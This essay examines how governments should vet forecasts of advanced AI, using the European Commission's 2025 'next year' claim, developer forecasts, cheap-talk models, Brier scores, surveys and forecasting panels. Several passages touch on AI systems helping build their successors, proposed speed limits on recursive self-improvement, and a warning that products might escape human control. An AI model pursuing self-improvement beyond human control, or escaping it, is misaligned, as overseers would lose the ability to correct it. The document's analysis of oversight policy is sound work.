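# How governments should source and vet forecasts of advanced AI capability

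## What governments need from an AI forecast, and the European Commission's 2025 claim

A capability forecast is a statement of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, ideally with a date and a probability attached. Governments use such forecasts when they set research budgets, plan electricity supply, write safety law, control exports of advanced chips or decide how many officials should test new models. They get forecasts from developers (the companies that build the most capable models), academics, professional forecasters, government laboratories that test models, foresight units inside ministries, advisory councils and international panels of scientists. The people who know most about the technology often stand to profit from what a government believes about it, so governments have to vet forecasts as well as find them.

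Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Others define it differently, and some researchers refuse to use the term. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, whether AGI or a lower one.

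### The parts of a usable forecast

A ministry can use a forecast that names a capability, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, and if it has no probability, the ministry cannot weigh it against the downsides of acting on it. Omitting the resolution criterion does the most damage, because people can agree on the forecast's wording and still disagree, when the date arrives, about whether it came true.

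Suppose that in May 2025 an adviser had put a 3 per cent probability on an AI system finding, by the end of 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed in Lean. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, and Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An AI system did find such a proof, in November 2026, so the forecast resolves as true. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and 1 is the worst possible score. The adviser scores (0.03 − 1)², or about 0.94, while a colleague who had said 60 per cent would have scored 0.16. One score proves little, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Over a hundred forecasts, the ministry can begin to tell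 skill from luck. It can also check calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20 per cent likely happen.

### Lead times and the two errors

Forecasts matter because governments often cannot wait and see. The European Union sets its long-term budget for seven years and negotiates it well before it starts. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, complained that officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020, that 90 per cent of the money was allocated from the start, and that the built-in flexibilities came to less than 4 per cent. In 2020 the language model that impressed people was OpenAI's GPT-3, which, as Negele and colleagues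 recall, had trouble multiplying three-digit numbers. Models would win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad during the years that budget covered.

The same thing is happening again with the budget for 2028 to 2034. In October 2026 a group of European entrepreneurs and scientists warned in an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), that whatever this budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". That is a little too strong, because the EU keeps some money flexible, but the signatories are right about the public budget calendar. Negele and colleagues reviewed some 300 documents and put a plausible window for AGI at 2030 to 2040, possibly earlier, with a lot of uncertainty. Five years of that window fall inside the budget now under negotiation. The negotiators have to assume something about AI in 2032, and leaving it out of the discussion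 means assuming it will not matter much.

Governments can go wrong in two ways. A hype error is acting on a forecast that puts a capability too early or too high. A dismissal error is failing to prepare because a forecast puts a capability too late or too low, or because earlier hype has made the government suspicious. Which error costs more depends on the decision. Suppose preparing for a capability costs €10 million and would avert a €200 million loss. Preparing then pays whenever the probability is above 10/200, or 5 per cent, so a forecast of 10 per cent is reason enough to act, even though most people would call that "unlikely" in conversation. If the preparation would avert only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. For a project that costs €150 million and would avert the full loss, the threshold is 75 per cent. The same forecast can therefore justify hiring model testers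 but not building a power station, so a forecast that says only "soon" or "not soon" is of little help to decision-makers.

Governments also need to know whether a forecast comes from an interested source, meaning a person or body that gains or loses money, power or standing according to what the government believes. The head of an AI company is an obvious example, and developers' forecasts tend to give early dates for reasons that go beyond salesmanship. But the definition covers many other people. The54's signatories include company founders, and they ask for a dedicated AI allocation and for public IT budgets to go to European AI providers. A campaigner known for calling AI overrated and a scientist known for warning about it both have standing at stake. If governments listened only to people with no interest in the answer, they would hear from few people who know the subject.

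### "Already next year"

In her speech to the budget conference on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen used AI as an example of how much the world had changed since negotiators settled the current budget. At that time, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year". In her next sentence, she said it was "simply impossible" to know in advance where innovation would have taken Europe by the end of the next budget.

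In context, von der Leyen's remark supports a reasonable argument for flexible spending. That argument required only the observation that expectations about AI had shifted a great deal in five years and might shift again, so she did not need to give a date. She presented an old forecast and a new one, with predicted dates 24 years apart, and attributed both only to "we". She attached no probability to the new forecast and did not explain what approaching human reasoning would look like.

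Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, wanted to know where the forecast came from. The ICCL requested access to the Commission's documents and later posted the reply on its website. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* in the Italian newspaper L'Indipendente. It cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature, and four people: Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic; Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies train on; and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI.

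The scientists who protested wrote that von der Leyen had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, and Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reported the same three names, leaving out Bengio. If L'Indipendente reported the reply accurately, the claim that the Commission listened only to people selling AI is incomplete but not badly wrong. Three of the four had a direct financial interest in high expectations, as the newspaper pointed out, and including one eminent academic does not establish that scientists in general expected the same thing for 2026. The appeal to staff knowledge is weaker still, since nobody outside the Commission can examine it.

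### The letter, the replies and the complaint

The ICCL published the scientists' open letter on 10 November 2025. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories. The number passed 200 within the week. The signatories came from computer science, cognitive science, psychology, sociology and ethics, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

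In the letter's opening, which the blogger peberanek reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, the scientists called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate". They wrote that the three executives had made "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", without empirical evidence or formal proof. They argued that a Commission president who repeats such statements without independent verification damages Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge and feeds a speculative bubble. As L'Indipendente quotes the letter, she also makes it harder for the Commission's staff to judge AI suppliers' claims just when they have to regulate those suppliers. This last point is the strongest, and it holds whether or not the forecast was correct, because an official who has heard the president repeat a company's claim as the institution's own view will find it awkward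 to question the company about it.

The signatories wanted von der Leyen to retract the statement, to have the Commission evaluate the marketing claims of AI companies diligently, and to seek impartial scientific evidence. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson responded that the Commission was not forecasting human-level AI for 2026. The spokesperson said its point was that AI was advancing "faster than older forecasts suggested", and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

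That is a sensible policy but a doubtful account of the speech. Von der Leyen had said that "we expect this to happen", and the spokesperson could deny a prediction of human-level AI only because she had used the word "approach". MLex had already dropped that word, summarising her claim as that AI would reach human-level reasoning. *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem* (Walsh, 2025) did the same, and also dated the speech to November instead of May. The Centre for Future Generations, writing about AI and jobs, had quoted the line as a sign that AI was advancing quickly enough to surprise even senior policymakers. Using the line as evidence in this way risks double counting, because a reader who treats the Commission president's expectation as separate from the executives' predictions counts those predictions twice.

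Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that the same speculation had also entered policy through the Commission's AI Continent plan, whose drafters expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Some of the costs they list are weaker examples than others. The Commission's in-house chatbot project, at an estimated €7 million over three years, is small for an institution of that size. The Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, before the speech, so the speech cannot have caused that spending. Data centres are a more serious concern, because the EU wants to triple its capacity in five to seven years, and they already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. If the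 demand fails to appear, retracting the forecast will not undo the construction.

The reply then caused a second dispute, because at least one of its links pointed to an address associated with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 14 November the ICCL announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Shrishak argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in a public document, even where staff have checked the output. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission responded that it had its own GPT tool, that "there is always human oversight" and that it had updated its staff guidelines that May.

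The link suggests that somebody used ChatGPT to find a source. L'Indipendente took it as proof that the EU drafts official communications by chatbot, but a person can find a source this way and still write every word of the letter. The link also doesn't show whether the speechwriters had the four names in May or an official looked for support after the request arrived. A note in the file from May 2025, recording the sentence's source and what that source had predicted, would have settled this and spared the Commission most of a three-month search.

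### The claim in hindsight

"Next year" meant 2026, and AI reasoning improved a great deal in that year. Negele and colleagues recorded that by the end of 2025 models had already reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, ranked among the world's best competitive programmers and beaten human doctors on some diagnostic tests. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years.

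The checking of that proof is a useful comparison for the argument over von der Leyen's sentence. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. One day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. This was possible so quickly because experts had already written the exact statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and vetted it there. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the files was Mathlib's statement and not an easier variant, and several independently written programs checked the logic. Sutherland ran further checks at MIT on the day of release (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) and found that all 175,187 modules compiled and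 that the main theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Anthropic has a strong interest in the claim, and its chief executive is one of the three men whose statements the scientists had dismissed as marketing. But the test did not depend on trusting the company, so nobody had to consider what it stood to gain.

No such test exists for "approach human reasoning". If the phrase means solving problems that defeat almost all humans, von der Leyen was right, and early. If it means AGI in the sense of matching humans at most economically useful cognitive work, even a great proof in number theory does not settle whether she was right. Negele and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", on which models that excel at formal mathematics and coding do much worse where a problem is ambiguous or calls for common sense. Their examples date from 2025 and models have improved since, but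 ability in one kind of reasoning is still a poor guide to ability in another, so forecasters have to specify which kind they mean. If the phrase means reasoning without human help, someone would have to decide how to count Alpöge's contribution. He guided the approach until, in words that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The word "approach" adds to the ambiguity, because AI could approach human reasoning for decades without reaching it. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the claim, because nobody can say whether the outcome was 1 or 0.

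The scientists' case has the same defect. They were right to call the statement unscientific, because the Commission president had stated an expectation without a source, a probability or a test. But they also called it inaccurate, which was a forecast of their own and would have required a definition of human reasoning and some account of how far AI was from it. That forecast has held up worse than hers. According to CADE's summary, the signatories stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Within about a year, an AI system had found a proof that no human had managed. The Commission's fallback position, that progress was outrunning the older forecasts, has turned out to be correct and would have been a better claim for the speech.

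In June 2026, more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments in particular not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). The Riemann proof came less than six months later. The declaration did not dismiss AI entirely, and a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union endorsed it while praising the "new and exciting opportunities" that AI offers. Still, an official who read it as a capability forecast and therefore cut back on preparation would have made a dismissal error on the advice of some of the best-qualified people in the world.

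Such an official, or anyone else who concluded that the claim was false because the executives profit from it, reasoned badly. Walsh makes the sound version of the argument in his column, which is that what industry figures tell politicians may or may not be true but is certainly partial. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some capability will arrive next year, and then hears a chief executive announce it. If the executive would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the capability were coming and 0.8 if it were not, the announcement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 and takes the official from 20 per cent to about 22. A group with nothing to gain, which would make the same announcement with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, would take the official to 43 per cent. The executive's announcement is therefore weak evidence for the claim,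 and the official still needs better evidence. It would be evidence against the claim only if executives were more likely to announce a capability when it is not coming than when it is, and the scientists offered no reason to think so.

The Commission may not have drawn this lesson. In her State of the Union address in September 2026, von der Leyen called for slower development of the most advanced models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, reported her reasons. She told the European Parliament that the chief executives of the most advanced companies had said it was time to slow down on models that improve themselves, and that if the people building the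 technology thought so, "then we should be too". The Commission had also relied on executives' word in 2025, when it was arguing about spending. Amodei had issued the call to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk had supported it. But the day before the speech, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had disagreed, arguing that competition already gives companies enough reason to build safely. Deferring to him instead would have led von der Leyen to the opposite policy.

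## What developers' own forecasts are worth as evidence

Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei run companies that build similar technology, and in September 2026 they disagreed in public about whether to slow its development. Both know far more about the technology than most officials do, and both stood to gain or lose from what governments did next. Governments need such people, but they can estimate roughly how much a forecast from one of them should change their views.

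### What the companies know

A developer tests a model for weeks or months before the public sees it. It knows how much computing power it has ordered for the next training run, and it can measure how much faster its staff work when AI helps them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, OpenAI tracked how much its researchers used coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs), what this cost relative to human labour, how the researchers spent their time and how many experiments they ran.

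METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, got an unusually close look at a developer's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate, and one version of the analysis, which included other developers' models, gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

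Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate reason but also suits the company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that the evaluators also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Testing public models from outside is not an easy substitute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the relevant abilities of these models were becoming harder to measure.

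Even with private evidence, developers remain uncertain about the future. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. Insiders know the recent past better than outsiders do, but they have to extrapolate from it like everyone else. Their advantage is large for a forecast about the next six months, when the model may already exist, and much smaller for a forecast about 2032. Anyone negotiating a seven-year budget mostly needs longer-range forecasts.

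### Which way the interests pull

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for American AI policy. In them it said it expected powerful AI, meaning systems about as able as Nobel prizewinners in most fields, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It also asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027. The forecast may well have been sincere, but both requests look more urgent the sooner a reader expects powerful AI.

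Investors also reward forecasts of early dates. In October 2026, the financial site that published 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) also reported in a headline that Anthropic was considering a stock-market listing and projecting that AI would add trillions to American GDP. Warnings can have commercial value as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down.

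Developers sometimes have reasons to understate their progress. A company that reports fast progress in a safety document may have to add safeguards, delay a release or answer a regulator's questions.

Jensen Huang is in a different position, because Nvidia sells chips. It sells more if customers expect AI to be very useful, and fewer if governments think AI is dangerous enough to restrict who can buy chips. Huang called the American export controls a failure in May 2025. He gains if people expect the benefits of AI soon and the dangers later, so officials should discount his reassurances about the dangers as well as his enthusiasm about the benefits.

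Some officials and investors have similarly mixed interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He favours light regulation, and Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. That position assumes AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for but not dangerous enough to justify slowing down. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, objects that he held hundreds of investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies while he made policy.

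An advocacy group has interests too, since its supporters expect it to find conflicts of interest. A charity that warns of imminent superintelligence will struggle to raise money if the expected date slips by twenty years. An academic known for exposing AI hype will find it awkward to admit that a model has done something remarkable. METR asks the public for donations, and its work would attract less attention if AI research were not speeding up. It took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of the company's models.

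### How much a costless statement can convey

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled what happens when an informed speaker advises a listener who has to act, the two want somewhat different things, and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. Economists call this the cheap-talk model. Suppose a company knows how many years remain until some milestone, while the government knows only that the number is between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. The government wants to plan for the true date, and the company wants it to plan for a date two years earlier. If the government believed exact dates, the company would subtract two years from the true one. The government would expect this and add the two years back, so the company would subtract four, and so on until the stated dates were meaningless.

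A vague forecast can still be informative when a company wants the government to plan for an earlier date than the true one. Suppose the company wants a plan that is two years early, but says only "soon" or "late". The government takes "soon" to mean up to 14 years and "late" to mean 14 to 20, and plans for the middle of the range, 7 or 17 years. If the company knows that the true figure is 16, it wants a plan for 14. That is closer to 17 than to 7, so it says "late". If the true figure is 10, it wants a plan for 8, which is closer to 7, so it says "soon". The company has no reason to lie in either case.

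If the company wanted the government to plan for a date only one year early, its forecasts could distinguish as many as three categories of date. If it wanted a date five or more years early, the government would learn nothing from its forecasts. The further the speaker's interests are from the listener's, the less a statement can convey when it carries no penalty for being false. In the two-year example, "soon" covers 14 years and "late" covers only six, so a late forecast from a company that leans towards early dates is more informative than an early one.

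The model leaves out some constraints on executives, who have reputations to lose and whose shareholders can sue over misleading statements, though American law protects many forecasts that carry suitable warnings. The model also assumes that the government knows which way the speaker leans and by how much, which is optimistic for a company that courts both investors and regulators. Asking more people does not always help. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001, in a related model, that a decision-maker gains nothing by adding a second expert who leans the same way as the first, but always gains by consulting two who lean in opposite directions. The European Commission relied on statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman, who all gain from high expectations of AI.

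An official can use probabilities to work out how much to discount a company's forecast. Suppose again that she sees a 20 per cent chance that a milestone is near, and that the company would say "soon" 95 per cent of the time if it were near and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, she would hear "soon" in 190 of the 200 where the milestone is near and in 640 of the 800 where it is not. Hearing "soon" should therefore raise her estimate only to 190 out of 830, or about 23 per cent. Three such companies saying "soon" would raise it to about 30 per cent if they judged independently, and less if they copied one another.

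Now suppose the company says "not soon", against its own interest. It would say this in 10 of the 200 cases and 160 of the 800, so her estimate drops to 10 out of 170, or about 6 per cent. That is a fall of 14 percentage points, compared with a change of 3 points when the company made the statement that suits it.

The 95 and 80 per cent figures are guesses, and the answer depends on them. If the company said "soon" only half the time when the milestone was not near, hearing it would raise her estimate to 32 per cent. She can improve the guesses by looking at how executives' earlier forecasts turned out.

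### The record of dated forecasts

Amodei made the best-known developer forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. The 90 per cent forecast was clearly wrong for the software industry as a whole, since even Google put its own share that spring at well over 30 per cent. But Amodei wrote in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. He was right about the direction but too early about the date, and an official who dismissed the forecast in 2025 would have been badly prepared for 2026.

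Elon Musk, who was building his own AI company, xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. That was a miss too, at least on a natural reading, because the best models of late 2025 still did badly at ambiguous problems that most people could handle. Sam Altman did better in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". That forecast came true with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a rival's model found and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026.

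None of the three forecasts included a probability. If "probably", "likely" and Amodei's more confident phrasing all meant 75 per cent, each miss has a Brier score of 0.56 and the hit scores 0.06, for an average of about 0.40. Saying 50 per cent every time would have earned a better score of 0.25. Three famous forecasts are too few to rank anyone, and people remember the bold ones. Even so, both missed forecasts were too early, as one would expect from the incentives.

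Company scientists can also underestimate progress. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. LeCun favoured a different approach to building AI, so his reputation was partly at stake too.

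The forecast in Anthropic's submission to the White House cannot be fully judged until early 2027. It is easier to score than most because the company listed what it meant by powerful AI, including Nobel-level ability across most disciplines and the ability to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. The forecast now looks right about mathematics but not yet about AI research, at least for the models that outsiders can test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

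Amodei made a related forecast in a January 2026 essay, which Kahn (2026) recommended more for its remedies than its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Amodei wrote that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help, which means January 2027 at the earliest. Because he said "may", the forecast will not be wrong if this does not happen, which is one reason for officials to ask for a probability when an executive makes such a claim.

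Governments can also compare what a company forecasts with what it buys. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses whether Anthropic was investing too little in computing power for a company that expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. A company may sincerely expect a boom and still spend cautiously, because it could go bankrupt if it orders chips for the boom and is wrong by a year. But a large gap between forecasts and spending still needs explaining, because spending commits a company's money in a way that talk does not.

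### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, its October 2026 safety report on a new model, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt, in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

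On 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was speaking to the Financial Times, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), and did not claim that the process ran on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu said self-improvement had helped make that pace possible.

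Both accounts can be true. AI could speed up many tasks without speeding up the whole research process, if people remained the bottleneck, and things may have changed in the weeks between the statements. But Argon was one of the four models, and the company had explained Argon's strong score in October without crediting AI. An official would need to see the capability index for the later models before deciding how far the lab had changed its view.

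The two statements may differ partly because they had different audiences. A finding of strong acceleration in the safety report would have raised questions about extra safeguards, so the October finding of "no significant acceleration" suited the company in front of regulators. Kavukcuoglu's account suited it in front of investors, since readers of the Financial Times include people who buy Alphabet's shares. Neither statement was clearly against the company's interest, although anyone who assumes that developers always exaggerate would think the October finding was.

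Anthropic's wording leaned the same way in a safety report. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

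Anthropic's public statement was probably accurate. But an official who assumed that developers always overstate their progress would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" as well below two, and ended up with a less accurate estimate. Before correcting for a company's interest, an official has to ask what the company wanted from the particular audience it was addressing.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

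On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for legislation covering the most advanced models, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the field as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he also warned against trusting big tech to regulate itself. At the time, the Democrats, who were more open to regulation than the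 White House, were about to take control of Congress.

Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. He argued that large companies can afford the rules and start-ups cannot, because the measures are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He had made the accusation before. In October 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted him accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and replied that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

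The fixed-cost argument is about who would have to comply, which anyone can check against a draft law, whereas nobody can settle an argument about Amodei's motives. Sacks made the fixed-cost argument more specific in October 2026, when he objected to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies at the frontier, but thought it would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches smaller companies every year. Congress could raise the threshold over time, but exempting small models has a drawback too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and customise.

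VandeHei and Allen think the plan should make Amodei's forecasts more believable. Leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for limits or regulation that week, and they observe that businesses have usually fought such limits. They conclude that "maybe we should believe them". Their argument would be stronger if the companies were asking for something that hurt only them. A law that slows every developer equally does little to weaken a leading company against its rivals. A warning that a product might escape human control also advertises the product's power, and repeating the warning more loudly adds no evidence that it is true.

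Ignoring a developer's forecast because of who made it would also be a poor method. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly saw the current AI leaders as a political liability, but an executive's unpopularity has no bearing on what models will be able to do. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) treats the need for regulation separately from the companies' role in it. He calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

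Anthropic's voluntary actions are better evidence than the rules it asks Congress to impose on everyone. It has delayed the first stage of training its next model by about six weeks, losing time to competitors who have made no such promise. The company may partly make up for this through a better reputation and easier recruiting. But even without those benefits, the delay would show only that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the pace of AI. It wouldn't show that they are right, since Amodei presumably also believed what he said about code in March 2025.

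## Surveys, forecasting panels and trend models, and how they have scored

Officials who do not want to depend on developers can turn to people who forecast AI without selling it. Some survey AI researchers, some run panels of practised forecasters, and some fit a curve to past test results and extend it. They also have reputations and funders to consider, but many publish dates and probabilities, so anyone can check how accurate their forecasts were.

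### Expert surveys

AI Impacts, a Californian research group, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. For the 2023 edition, Katja Grace and her colleagues emailed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and about 15 per cent of them replied, 2,778 in all. Respondents gave either the years by which a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening, or the probability that it would happen by each of three given years. The group fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and then averaged the distributions.

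In Grace and her colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the average forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the 69-year gap makes little sense. Slow adoption cannot explain it, because both questions were about feasibility. An adviser could therefore accurately quote either 2047 or 2116 as the view of AI researchers. Respondents asked for the probability by a given year also implied later dates than those asked for the year matching a given probability.

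Survey answers also change quickly. The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 little more than a year later. The shift came around the time that ChatGPT appeared.

Researchers have predicted some narrower milestones too late and others too early. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. The 2016 respondents also expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but none did. AI researchers know how the current methods work, but few of them practise forecasting or find out how accurate their forecasts are.

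### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels use people who practise forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month exercise in 2022 with 169 participants, including experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

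By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three about AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

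On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. A guess of 50 per cent would have scored better, at 0.25, but it scores 0.25 on every question. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3 per cent happen about once in 43 times, and over many such questions she would average 0.02. One result is too little evidence to tell whether the superforecasters were unlucky on this question or misunderstood the field. It does favour the experts somewhat, since they gave the outcome nearly four times the probability.

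The other three AI questions add less evidence than they seem to, because the same improvement in language models drove all four results, making them closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a combined chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but those figures would be valid only if the questions were independent.

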